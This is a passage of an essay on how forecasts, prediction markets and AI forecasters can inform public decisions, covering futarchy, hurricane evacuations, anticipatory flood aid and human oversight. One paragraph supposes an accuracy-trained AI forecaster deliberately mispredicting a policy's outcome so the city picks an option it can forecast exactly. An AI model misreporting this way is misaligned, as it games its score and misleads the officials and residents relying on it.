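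In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2023), Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman had people read descriptions of decisions that companies had made by algorithm and rate how legitimate the decisions were. Decisions with good outcomes got higher ratings. Notices and impact assessments generally made no difference, but a chance to appeal made bad outcomes more acceptable. Neither a good outcome nor an appeal could make up for a decision based on race or on something arbitrary, such as the day of the week.

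In a related study of public decisions such as parole, Waldman and Martin (2022) found that human oversight made an algorithm seem more legitimate even when the algorithm was likely to make serious errors. So a city could win acceptance for a poor system by assigning an official to oversee it, even if the official never corrects its errors.

There is also good evidence that people trust algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people watch an algorithm or a person make forecasts, then choose whose forecasts their bonus would depend on. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had just watched it beat the person, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. This is a particular problem for a well-calibrated forecaster, because events it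 gives a 70% chance will fail to happen about 30% of the time, and each of those forecasts can look like a mistake.

In experiments reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The effect weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than other people did, which made them less accurate.

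The two results are compatible because most of Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail, while many of Dietvorst and colleagues' had. Together they suggest that people trust an unfamiliar algorithm too much at first, then too little after seeing it make a few errors. In both cases, people don't base their trust on the algorithm's full record, which is the only thing that could justify it.

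People also find reasons to dismiss forecasts they dislike. The Astral Codex Ten post describes asking two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause the writer's own movement was funding. The forecasters put the chances at 1% and 2.2%. The writer decided that the question was probably outside their competence, and admitted that this looked bad in an essay about other people's failure to trust AI forecasts. He may have been right, given the forecasters' record on AI, but he had not raised the same doubt about their answers on the common cold.

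### What a bought forecast leaves out

Harford raises a different concern that would remain even if AI forecasts were perfectly accurate and people trusted them the right amount. He compares buying a forecast to having a language model write an essay. However good the essay is, the person who prompted it hasn't done the thinking that writing it requires. Likewise, much of the value of a forecasting exercise comes from experts and decision-makers working through what might happen together. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarized, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind.

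Suppose a council asks an AI system how likely a water meadow is to flood in the next thirty years, and receives a probability and 200 sources. If councillors had to make their own estimates, they would have to find out when the meadow last flooded, what has changed upstream, and why their colleagues' estimates differ from theirs. Their estimates might be less accurate, but they would better understand what they disagree about. They could also tell when new evidence should change the forecast, which is hard for someone who has only read the AI's answer.

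The cost of this work limits Harford's argument. Astral Codex Ten points out that a team of human superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so for most questions the alternative to an $8 forecast is no forecast. A council loses little by buying its estimate of next month's petrol price, but it loses much more if it buys the forecast for the water meadow and skips the discussion, because its members will have to defend their decision to the people who live there.

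## Could voters choose the goals and let forecasts choose the policies?

The council could defend its decision about the water meadow more easily if residents had chosen its goal and forecasters had supplied only the predictions. Two well-developed proposals would organize government roughly this way. In one, citizens choose society's aims and experts help find the means. In the other, voters choose a measure of success and betting markets choose the policies.

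### Citizens in the driver's seat

Thomas Christiano (2012), in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens*, argues that citizens are in the "driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims, meaning the things people value for their own sake and the trade-offs between them. For example, residents would decide how much flood risk to accept for 500 new homes, and engineers would help work out where the homes could go. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, explains that citizens would mostly choose between packages of aims that parties prepared, and that politicians would turn the winning package into policy with the experts' help.

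Citizens who chose only the goals would depend on knowledge they don't have. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, replies that everyone already does this with doctors and mechanics, and would be much worse off otherwise. But it is harder for voters to tell whether a tax reform worked than for drivers to tell whether a car repair did. Christiano therefore sets conditions for trusting the experts. They must hold varied views, so that no single group dominates the advice. Citizens must be able to see, at least roughly, whether policies pursue the aims they chose. There must also be a chain of people between experts and voters, each able to understand the one before. An economist can explain a finding to a policy analyst, who can explain most of it to a journalist or politician, who can explain the main points to voters.

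Each link in that chain can lose information. A hydrologist's "between 1% and 8% a year" may become "about 3%" in an engineer's report and "low risk" in the newspaper. Ivanković adds that people often choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Residents might accept a plan if told that 90% of homes will stay dry, but reject it if told that 10% will flood. Whoever words the question can therefore influence which aims citizens choose.

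Christiano's system also relies on politicians to use the experts' advice faithfully. The second proposal would take that discretion away from them.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) named his proposal "futarchy". He thinks democracies often adopt policies that somebody knew, or could have found out, were harmful. He would rather pay anyone who can improve a forecast, whatever their credentials, than put experts in charge. In *Futarchy*, he warns that experts in charge might serve themselves and would soon stop being the people who know most.

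Under futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its calculation. The measure might start from national income and add health, leisure or the state of the environment. When someone proposes a policy, traders in two markets bet on what the measure will be, one market assuming the policy is adopted and the other assuming it isn't. If the price is clearly higher in the market that assumes adoption, the policy becomes law. The market for the option that isn't chosen cancels its trades and returns everyone's money.

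Suppose the city adopts this system and defines an index from 0 to 100 that combines housing, flood damage and health ten years from now. Each contract pays one cent per point. Contracts trade at 62 cents in the market that assumes houses on the water meadow and at 58 cents in the market that assumes none. A trader who expects the houses to raise the index to 66 buys 1,000 contracts in the first market for $620.

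| What happens | Trader receives | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The city builds, and the index reaches 66 | $660 | $40 gain |
| The city builds, and the index reaches 55 | $550 | $70 loss |
| The city doesn't build | $620 refund | none |

Because of the refund, a trader in the first market needs to consider only futures in which the city builds. The 62-cent price is therefore a conditional forecast of 62 points, and since 62 is more than 58, the city builds.

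Hanson adds several safeguards. The price difference might have to last two weeks and be at least twice the usual gap between buyers' and sellers' offers. Courts could strike down policies that violated constitutional rights. Traders in another market could veto a policy by predicting that it would lower welfare as representatives will define it a year later. For example, if the city forgot to include wildlife in its index, traders who expected it to add wildlife within a year could block the houses.

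His case for markets rests on their record against other forecasters. Markets were closer than major opinion polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and they beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. But polls are easy to beat as forecasts, since they measure how people would vote today, and none of these markets was used to choose a policy.

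### Does a higher price mean a better policy?

The prices are conditional forecasts, and in the hypothetical election a perfect forecast of that kind made the better party look worse. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve this problem.

In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders bet on each, the organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price, and contracts on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads. Coin A is the better choice on present knowledge, but suppose traders expect to learn before the market closes which way coin B always lands. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it, and its holders will get $1. If it always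 lands tails, the organizer will flip coin A instead, and coin B's holders will get their money back. Paying 90 cents for a contract on coin B is therefore a good deal, although its chance of heads is only 59%.

Someone tried this in 2025 on Manifold, a play-money betting site, and coin B's price rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are badly biased but says the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before somebody decides. A city could avoid this by announcing exactly when it will decide, letting officials with inside knowledge trade, and using only the prices just before the decision. If it isn't sure when to decide, it can include "wait" among the options. In the coin example, the prices were right by the time the market closed because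 traders had learned what coin B was.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, an online essay, replies that traders can create the bias themselves. Its example is a proposal for a giant bronze bull in Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars and slightly reduce welfare. Suppose that good and bad times are equally likely, that the welfare index is 70 in good times and 50 in bad times, and that the bull would lower it by one point in either case. Traders expect the market to approve the bull in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times, because only a confident country would waste the money. The index then averages 65 when the market approves the bull and 54 when it rejects it. A trader who priced only the bull's own effect would lose money, so the market approves the bull even though it reduces welfare.

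This can happen only if traders learn something new from the approval. If everyone can see just before the deadline that the bull is far ahead, they learn nothing new about the economy when it is approved. The danger is greater when the prices are close and each trader has different information, which is also when a government would most want a market's help.

Deciding at random would keep the state of the economy from influencing the choice. But if the city tossed a coin for only 5% of decisions, the averages in the bull example would move only to 64.7 and 54.3. The city could instead cancel every bet except those on decisions it made by coin toss. The prices of the remaining bets would measure the policy's own effect, but they would be cheaper to manipulate.

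### Can somebody buy a policy?

A developer who would earn $10 million from the water meadow might willingly lose $1 million in the forecasting market to push up the price for building there. Hanson replies that other traders would notice and profit by selling to the developer, which would push the price back down. He adds that manipulators might even make prices more accurate, since the money they lose attracts better-informed traders, and cites laboratory experiments in support. The Manifold article rejects this because manipulators can earn money elsewhere and may take a long time to lose enough to stop. Hanson's reply is more convincing for a national market with thousands of well-funded traders than for a city where six people understand the river.

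Even a trader with no stake in the policy may profit from a bad choice. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof of this by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose the market correctly prices policy A at 60 cents but prices policy B at 45 cents when it is worth 55. An informed trader who corrects B's price to 55 earns nothing, because the city still chooses A and refunds the bets on B. But if the trader keeps buying until B reaches 61 cents, the city chooses B. The trader pays about 53 cents on average for contracts worth 55, and the city adopts the worse policy. Other traders could prevent this only if they knew enough to sell as the price rose.

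Counting only the bets on randomly decided questions removes that incentive but creates one to manipulate prices. In the essay on futarchy as a parasite, a hypothetical city chooses between two contractors. It picks at random 1% of the time, counting only those bets, and otherwise usually hires the contractor with the higher price. The worse contractor would risk its money in only 0.5% of cases but win the contract in 79% of cases, so it could afford to stake almost 160 times the contract's value on keeping its own price high. Honest traders could counter this more cheaply if allowed to use the same money in hundreds of markets at once, since nearly all the bets would be cancelled.

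### What the measure leaves out

The city's index doesn't measure whether children still play on the meadow. Hanson proposes adding whatever is missing, even if the measurement is rough. For instance, several independent commissions could score the beauty of city centres, and the index could use the middle score. Random errors in such scores would do little harm, because traders only need to predict the average.

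Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the index counts homes but not their size, the markets will favour tiny flats. Hanson concedes that traders would approve policies that raised the error in a measure as readily as policies that raised welfare. He answers that businesses manage the same problem when they set bonuses, and that any government that learns from statistics faces it. But a manager who sees a salesperson exploiting the bonus scheme can object at once. Under futarchy, a policy that exploits the index becomes law unless traders in the veto market expect representatives to fix the index within the year.

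People also care about how results are achieved. Someone may accept a small rise in flood risk but refuse to let the city demolish her home, however much the index would gain. Hanson allows the measure to count some actions as good or bad in themselves, so representatives could include a penalty for each forced demolition. But they would have to choose its size before they knew whose home was at stake. People often discover what they think of a trade-off only when they face a particular case, so they might want to change the penalty once they saw the proposal. Hanson suggests that representatives test each definition on real and hypothetical choices, which would help but can't cover every case. By adding such penalties, representatives would also write more policy into the measure, and Hanson wants courts to prevent them from doing that too directly.

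The woman who loses her home may also get no explanation. A price of 62 cents combines many traders' reasons, but nobody can tell from it what they were. Hanson presents this as an advantage for voters who cherish their political illusions. It conflicts with Lazar's view that people need to be able to see how those in power are treating them. *Prediction Laundering* (2026), which examines the betting site Polymarket, argues that such markets turn contested beliefs and value judgements into a seemingly neutral percentage that hides the disputes behind it.

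Hanson's partial answer is that traders who have already placed their bets gain by persuading others, so many would publish their arguments, and anyone who found a mistake could profit from it. But that gives residents with savings a better way to object than residents without any. Christiano's chain of explanations is slower and less precise, but a resident can challenge it by asking a question at a public meeting.

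### Decision markets in use

In 2003 the US government cancelled a planned market that Hanson had helped design to forecast events in the Middle East under different American policies. Critics had called it "Terrorism Futures".

Ford tried a milder version internally in the mid-2000s. Traders bet on whether customers would like a new feature if Ford tested it. Economists who studied the results found that traders had greatly overrated the features with low and middling market prices. The essay on the bronze bull suggests that traders may have treated a decision to test a feature as evidence that it was good. But Ford may have cancelled some of the bets, which would have given traders little reason to correct those prices.

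Most real decision markets are now in cryptocurrency, where they govern decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online groups that usually let members vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, quotes the investor Ali Yahya, who says a decade of DAOs has shown that "direct democracy is a bad idea". MetaDAO, which began the first large-scale use of futarchy, replaces the vote with two markets in a group's own token. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a proposal to cut the rewards a group pays its users by 70%, with a 3% threshold for the gap between the two markets' prices. The cut would go ahead if the token traded at $1.05 in the "pass" market and $1.00 in the "fail" market, but not if the "pass" price were only $1.02.

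By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, an average of about $2.3 million each, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. Use has grown quickly. MetaDAO hosted six token launches in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in each earlier quarter of that year, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. Some well-known projects have used decision markets while keeping ordinary token voting. The co-founder of one crypto company told Blockworks that "one great success" would make futarchy the default.

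These figures don't show that the markets made better decisions than a vote would have, because nobody can see how the same group would have done under voting. Proposers have also found weaknesses. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to raise the "pass" price without making the token more valuable, and concludes that secure decision markets still need human reviewers.

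A DAO is also an unusually easy case. Its members mostly want one thing, a higher token price, which the market measures every second. Much of a token's value comes from buyers' confidence, so even a bronze bull might raise the price by impressing them. Members who dislike a decision can also sell their tokens and leave more easily than a family whose street floods can move to another city.

### Replacing the market with an AI

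Since AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on many short-term questions, a city could ask one to predict its index with and without each policy. This would cost a few dollars and wouldn't need a crowd of traders with money to risk, so no trader would gain by pushing up a price. The city could ask about dozens of outcomes separately, such as rents, flood deaths and the number of forced moves, so councillors could see what a single index hides. It could also ask directly what each policy would *cause*.

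But the city would lose the traders' independence. If 100 traders each miss the true figure by about 10 points, and their errors are unrelated, their average will miss by only about 1 point. If the city instead runs one AI model 100 times, and 8 points of the model's typical error come from its training and appear in every run, the average will still miss by about 8. A resident who knows that a culvert is blocked could use that knowledge to profit in a betting market, but an AI forecaster will miss the blockage unless somebody reports it.

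The AI's owner could also change the forecasts at no cost. A developer who manipulates a market has to risk money, and other traders can see the price move. A company that adjusts its model might shift every forecast in the city by two points without anyone outside the company noticing, and might even do so by accident.

Training an AI only for accuracy may itself create an incentive to distort a decision, as in the bank run example. Suppose policy A would certainly bring an index of 50, while policy B would bring 40 or 80 with equal probability, an average of 60. If the forecaster honestly predicted 60 for B, the city would choose B, and the forecast would miss by 20 points. If it predicted 49 for B, the city would choose A, and the forecast of 50 for A would be exactly right. The city would lose ten points on average, and nobody would see how B would have turned out. Occasionally choosing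 B at random would expose the error, but the city would have to accept some policies it expected to be worse.

### Would prior consent make the results legitimate?

Suppose 60% of residents vote for futarchy in a referendum, and a year later the market forecasts lead to approval for houses on the meadow. The voters chose the procedure, which is a reasonable answer to Estlund's question about what makes someone boss. Losers in a democracy often have to accept laws they voted against, and a council may bind itself to a rule, as the Dutch did when they fixed the water level at which their storm barrier closes. The decision to build would get its authority from the referendum, and the markets' accuracy would only have been a good reason to vote for futarchy.

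That authority depends on what the voters knew. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may decide the details and hidden values of a decision market even when members approve it in a routine vote. If residents approved "a measure of welfare" and officials later chose how many homes were worth one flood death, the residents didn't consent to that trade-off. They also didn't consent to the procedure they got if the city told them that prices show the effects of policies and the prices turn out to reflect something else.

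It also depends on whether voters can change their minds. The 40% who voted no, and people who move to the city later, have reason to accept an ordinary law partly because they can campaign to repeal it. Under Hanson's full proposal, representatives control the index and the markets control policy, so opponents of the houses would have to persuade traders or get the index changed. A court might strike down a change aimed too directly at the houses. The referendum would therefore have taken away part of the power to repeal policies, which helps make it fair to expect losers to comply.

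Prior consent could therefore justify using a market to set parking charges that keep a few spaces free on every street, if residents had agreed on that goal and the council could end the scheme at any meeting. It is a much weaker justification for using markets to govern the whole city. Futarchy would be easier to accept if voters could repeal any single policy, but then the final decision would rest with voters instead of the markets.

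## How can forecasts guide a decision without taking it over?

If voters and the officials they elect keep the final decision, the simplest way for them to use a good forecast is as advice. American officials treat hurricane forecasts this way, even though an AI model now predicts a storm's path better than the government's own forecasters.

### Hurricane forecasts and evacuation orders

The National Hurricane Center publishes the official US forecast of each storm's track and strength. Its forecasters combine several computer models, including, since 2025, one from Google DeepMind. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry reports that DeepMind's track forecasts for the year up to 6 September were more accurate than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days ahead. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength.

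DeepMind's model did well again in October, when Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. Conventional models at first predicted that the storm would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Three days ahead, it also predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). The official forecast was more accurate on the storm's strength. Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year (NOAA, 2026, *Hurricane season wrap-up*), so most of the 2026 evidence on hurricanes comes from the Pacific.

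This success gave DeepMind no say in who had to leave. Florida's counties issued the evacuation orders, which differed even between neighbours. Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Evacuations and Shelters Open Across Northwest Florida as Isaias Approaches* (2026) reports that Okaloosa County ordered people out of coastal areas in Zones A and B, while neighbouring Walton County, where officials feared a storm surge of up to seven feet, included Zone C. In South Carolina, only the governor can issue a mandatory order, according to The Conversation's *The science, skill and luck behind evacuation order calls*.

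An evacuation decision depends on facts that a track forecast doesn't contain, which is one reason to keep the two separate. The State of Rhode Island's *How Evacuation Decisions Are Made* tells officials to give people enough time to leave before winds reach 39 miles an hour, and to schedule the evacuation so they can travel in daylight.

The decision also requires a judgement about risk, as it did with the city's flood barriers. Suppose a new model cuts the typical error in a storm's predicted landfall from 100 miles to 70. A state that clears the coast for one typical error on each side of the predicted point would now evacuate 140 miles of coast instead of 200. A more cautious state that allows for two typical errors on each side would evacuate 280 miles instead of 400. The better model reduces the evacuation under both policies, but a state still has to decide how much risk to accept.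 A Florida county's emergency director told WPTV, in *What factors lead to hurricane evacuation orders in Palm Beach County*, that managers have to "err on the side of caution".

Elected officials also answer to voters for the result, and voters can't remove DeepMind's engineers. The National Governors Association (2018) warns that a badly handled evacuation could become a governor's unwanted legacy. Leaving the decision with officials involves little loss of accuracy, because they can use a better forecast as soon as it exists. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning, which helps a county no matter who signs the evacuation order.

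The most accurate forecast isn't always the easiest to act on, because a model's predicted track can swing back and forth every 6 or 12 hours. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors, but its early forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones. The Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid such jumps, since a county can't evacuate an island and reverse the order six hours later. When a jump turns out to be right, the official forecast is slower to reflect it.

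Advice helps only if somebody acts on it in time, and in Kerr County nobody did. Aid agencies have tried to prevent such delays by agreeing beforehand which actions a forecast will trigger.

### Aid that a flood forecast releases

Humanitarian aid usually arrives after a disaster. Agencies appeal for money, and politics can delay or reduce what they get, as Poole of the Centre for Disaster Protection points out. Under "anticipatory action", agencies and donors agree in advance who will receive help and which forecast will trigger the funding.

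The Bangladesh Red Crescent began developing flood thresholds in 2015, according to the *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office. The UN adopted an existing Red Crescent trigger for the Jamuna River in 2020. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes its two stages. The first started telephone calls to check recipients' details. It required a chance of more than 50%, forecast ten days ahead, that the river would stay for three days above a level it reaches about once in five years. The second released the cash, and required a five-day forecast of water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

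Splitting the trigger this way matches each threshold to the cost of a false alarm. At just over 50%, almost half the alarms will be false. That is tolerable if the agencies have only made phone calls, but expensive if they have already paid thousands of families.

The river met the first condition on 4 July 2020 and the second on 11 July. The World Food Programme (WFP) sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, about two weeks' food spending. More than half of them got it on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak. The previous year, UN-funded cash had arrived 100 days after the flood's peak.

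To find out whether the money helped, Pople and colleagues surveyed 6,803 of these households and 2,235 others from the same lists that had not received it because they had no working account with the one mobile-payment company WFP used. The table gives the estimated difference.

| | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
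| Children ate three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The survey took place about three months after the payment, so the gains, though modest, had lasted. Adults' diets showed no clear improvement. The study wasn't a randomized trial, and recipients had slightly more schooling, so they may have differed in other ways too. The payment may also have worked partly as a flood warning. Because the main comparison is between cash and no cash, the study provides less evidence about how much families gained from getting the money *early*.

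The method has spread anyway. A second activation in July 2024 reached 478,140 people, according to the Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025). UN Bangladesh's *Anticipatory Action Mechanisms in Bangladesh* (2026) reports 24 such schemes, covering eight hazards.

Agreeing on the rules in advance makes these schemes easier to justify. The agencies choose the threshold before they know which flood it will apply to, so nobody can hold back money from an unpopular district once the water rises, and anyone can check whether the agencies followed the rule. But an agreement has the most authority over the people who made it. Scott (2023), in *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?*, found that most of the people she interviewed spoke of "informing" government departments rather than designing the scheme with them. This matters less when agencies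 are giving people cash than it would if they were ordering people to leave home.

A fixed trigger also misses whatever its designers left out. In 2022 the UN scheme paid nothing after a severe flash flood in north-eastern Bangladesh, which it didn't cover. The government and others criticized the scheme, although the UN fund behind it sent other emergency money. A newer trigger for flash floods has had a problem with timing. WFP (2026) reports that water already covered the crop fields on the day in April when officials confirmed that the river at Moulavibazar had met the trigger.

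After the 2022 flood, some agencies asked for freedom to move money wherever they saw need. That would bring back the discretion the trigger was supposed to remove. The scheme already has a narrower exception, which lets the UN's most senior official in the country stop a payment after the river meets the threshold. Almost everyone Scott interviewed wanted to keep it. She recommends written rules on who may overrule the trigger, in what circumstances, on what information and after consulting whom.

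### A duty to give reasons

Officials can also remain free to depart from expert advice as long as they explain why. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, an independent committee recommends a limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period. The government may set a different limit, but it must publish its reasons.

Suppose the city's plan calls for evacuation at a 30% chance of flooding, the forecaster gives 40%, and the mayor decides against it. She might write that a broken gauge upstream has made the forecast too high. The city can test that kind of claim by recording her own estimate each time and comparing its accuracy with the forecaster's. Or she might accept the 40% but write that moving hospital patients at night would endanger more people than it saved. The argument is then about the danger of moving patients rather than the chance of flooding. In an emergency,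 she could publish her reasons the next morning.

If the duty to give reasons covers only departures from the forecast, cautious officials will tend to follow the forecast. An official who rejects it must put her name to a document that critics will quote if she is wrong, and she can avoid writing one by following the forecast, even a bad one. Over time, what was meant as advice will come to determine the decision. British chancellors already feel this kind of pressure from the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecasts. The city could reduce the pressure on its own officials by asking for reasons after every major flood decision, including decisions to do what the forecast suggested.

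### Can a human overseer catch the mistakes?

Governments increasingly promise that a person will be able to overrule the algorithms they use. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills and official documents on such oversight. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

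Green found that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do any of the jobs these policies give them. He also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look safe and letting agencies and suppliers blame a junior employee for failing to catch an error. Waldman and Martin found that human oversight makes even an error-prone algorithm seem more legitimate, which supports his worry.

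Reviewers can make a system's results worse even when they catch many of its mistakes. Suppose a system gets 10 cases in 100 wrong. A reviewer overrules it 12 times, correcting four of its 10 errors but changing eight right answers to wrong ones. The total number of errors rises from 10 to 14. If all mistakes are equally bad, overruling helps only when the reviewer is right more than half the time she overrules.

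Newer evidence is less discouraging but supports the same conclusion. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to be less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better, and more accurate than the person alone when the person was better. In 2026 the Hurricane Center's forecasts had larger track errors than DeepMind's predictions even though its forecasters could see those predictions, but they accepted part of that gap for the sake of consistency.

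Overseers can help when they have enough time and information besides the forecast. A fault made the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, display wrong scores. Staff, who had other information about the families, were more likely to overrule those scores than the correct ones, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020. The UN official in Bangladesh is in a good position too, since she considers one river a few times a year and can telephone the forecasters. A caseworker who has to approve dozens of scores a day has neither the time nor the extra information.

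Green would require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, with evidence that any human check works, and to win public approval before starting. The city could gather such evidence with little effort by showing its duty officer 100 old forecasts, ten of them deliberately altered, and counting how many of the altered ones she catches and how many good ones she rejects.

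### Other safeguards

The duty officer would do better if she knew where the forecaster is weak, so the city should publish separate scores for each type of question. Lowry writes that last year the European weather centre's AI model looked as promising as DeepMind's on storm tracks, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than simple historical averages. A county worried about storm surge could have missed that weakness if it had seen only a single overall score.

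A second forecast is useful mainly when it disagrees with the first. Before Isaias, some models predicted landfall in Louisiana and others in Florida. County officials who saw both predictions would have known how uncertain the track was, but if they had seen only the average, they might have expected landfall somewhere in between. Averages usually do well over many storms, so officials need both the average and the individual forecasts. But several AI models that learned from the same past storms may all be wrong about a storm unlike any of those, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring.

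Neither safeguard deals with values. To do that, the city would have to publish its threshold and the value judgement behind it, and invite residents to challenge them. *What is legitimate decision support?* (Meinard and Tsoukiàs, 2022) argues that advice is legitimate if the adviser's justification convinces the people concerned and the adviser has actively sought as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. The paper contrasts this with validity, which concerns only whether the advice makes sense to the analyst and the client. Around 1970, New York's fire department commissioned a study of where to put its fire stations. The study succeeded technically, but politicians and unions opposed it so strongly that the city got much less benefit from it.

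Their second condition is more important, because someone could meet the first just by being persuasive. It is also hard to know when an adviser has heard enough objections. The city would have to collect them when it sets the threshold, because nobody can do so while the river is rising.

Some residents will disagree with the city's decision, whatever it is. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested what might help people accept such decisions. All 181 participants in their experiment faced decisions that went against their preferences, on proposals such as a $30 minimum wage. Some could explore a chart of other people's predicted views and listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. These participants saw the decisions as more legitimate and trusted them more, but they weren't consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed.

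No one's wages depended on the result, so people who would lose from a real decision may be harder to win over. The method might also make people accept a bad decision. Still, the help came from hearing from other people, which a city could offer at a public meeting without any forecast.

People who lose from a decision also need a way to change it if it is wrong about them. If a flood map lowers the value of a house, its owner should be able to show that the house stands two metres higher than the map assumes, and the person who hears the appeal must have the power to correct the map. Appeals suit maps and benefit claims much better than evacuation orders, because people have to obey an evacuation order before anyone can hear their appeal. After an evacuation, the city can only review the order and compensate people for any mistakes.

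Finally, any standing the city gives a forecaster should expire. Developers now update AI weather models within months or even weeks, according to Meszaros, so a good record may belong to a version that no longer runs. If the arrangement lapses after two years, or whenever the supplier makes a major change, the council has to review the scores again before renewing it. Councillors might renew it without reading them, and too many renewals would disrupt a service people rely on. DeepMind's open release of its cyclone model could help limit that disruption, because a weather agency could keep running the version it has tested while it builds a record for the new one.
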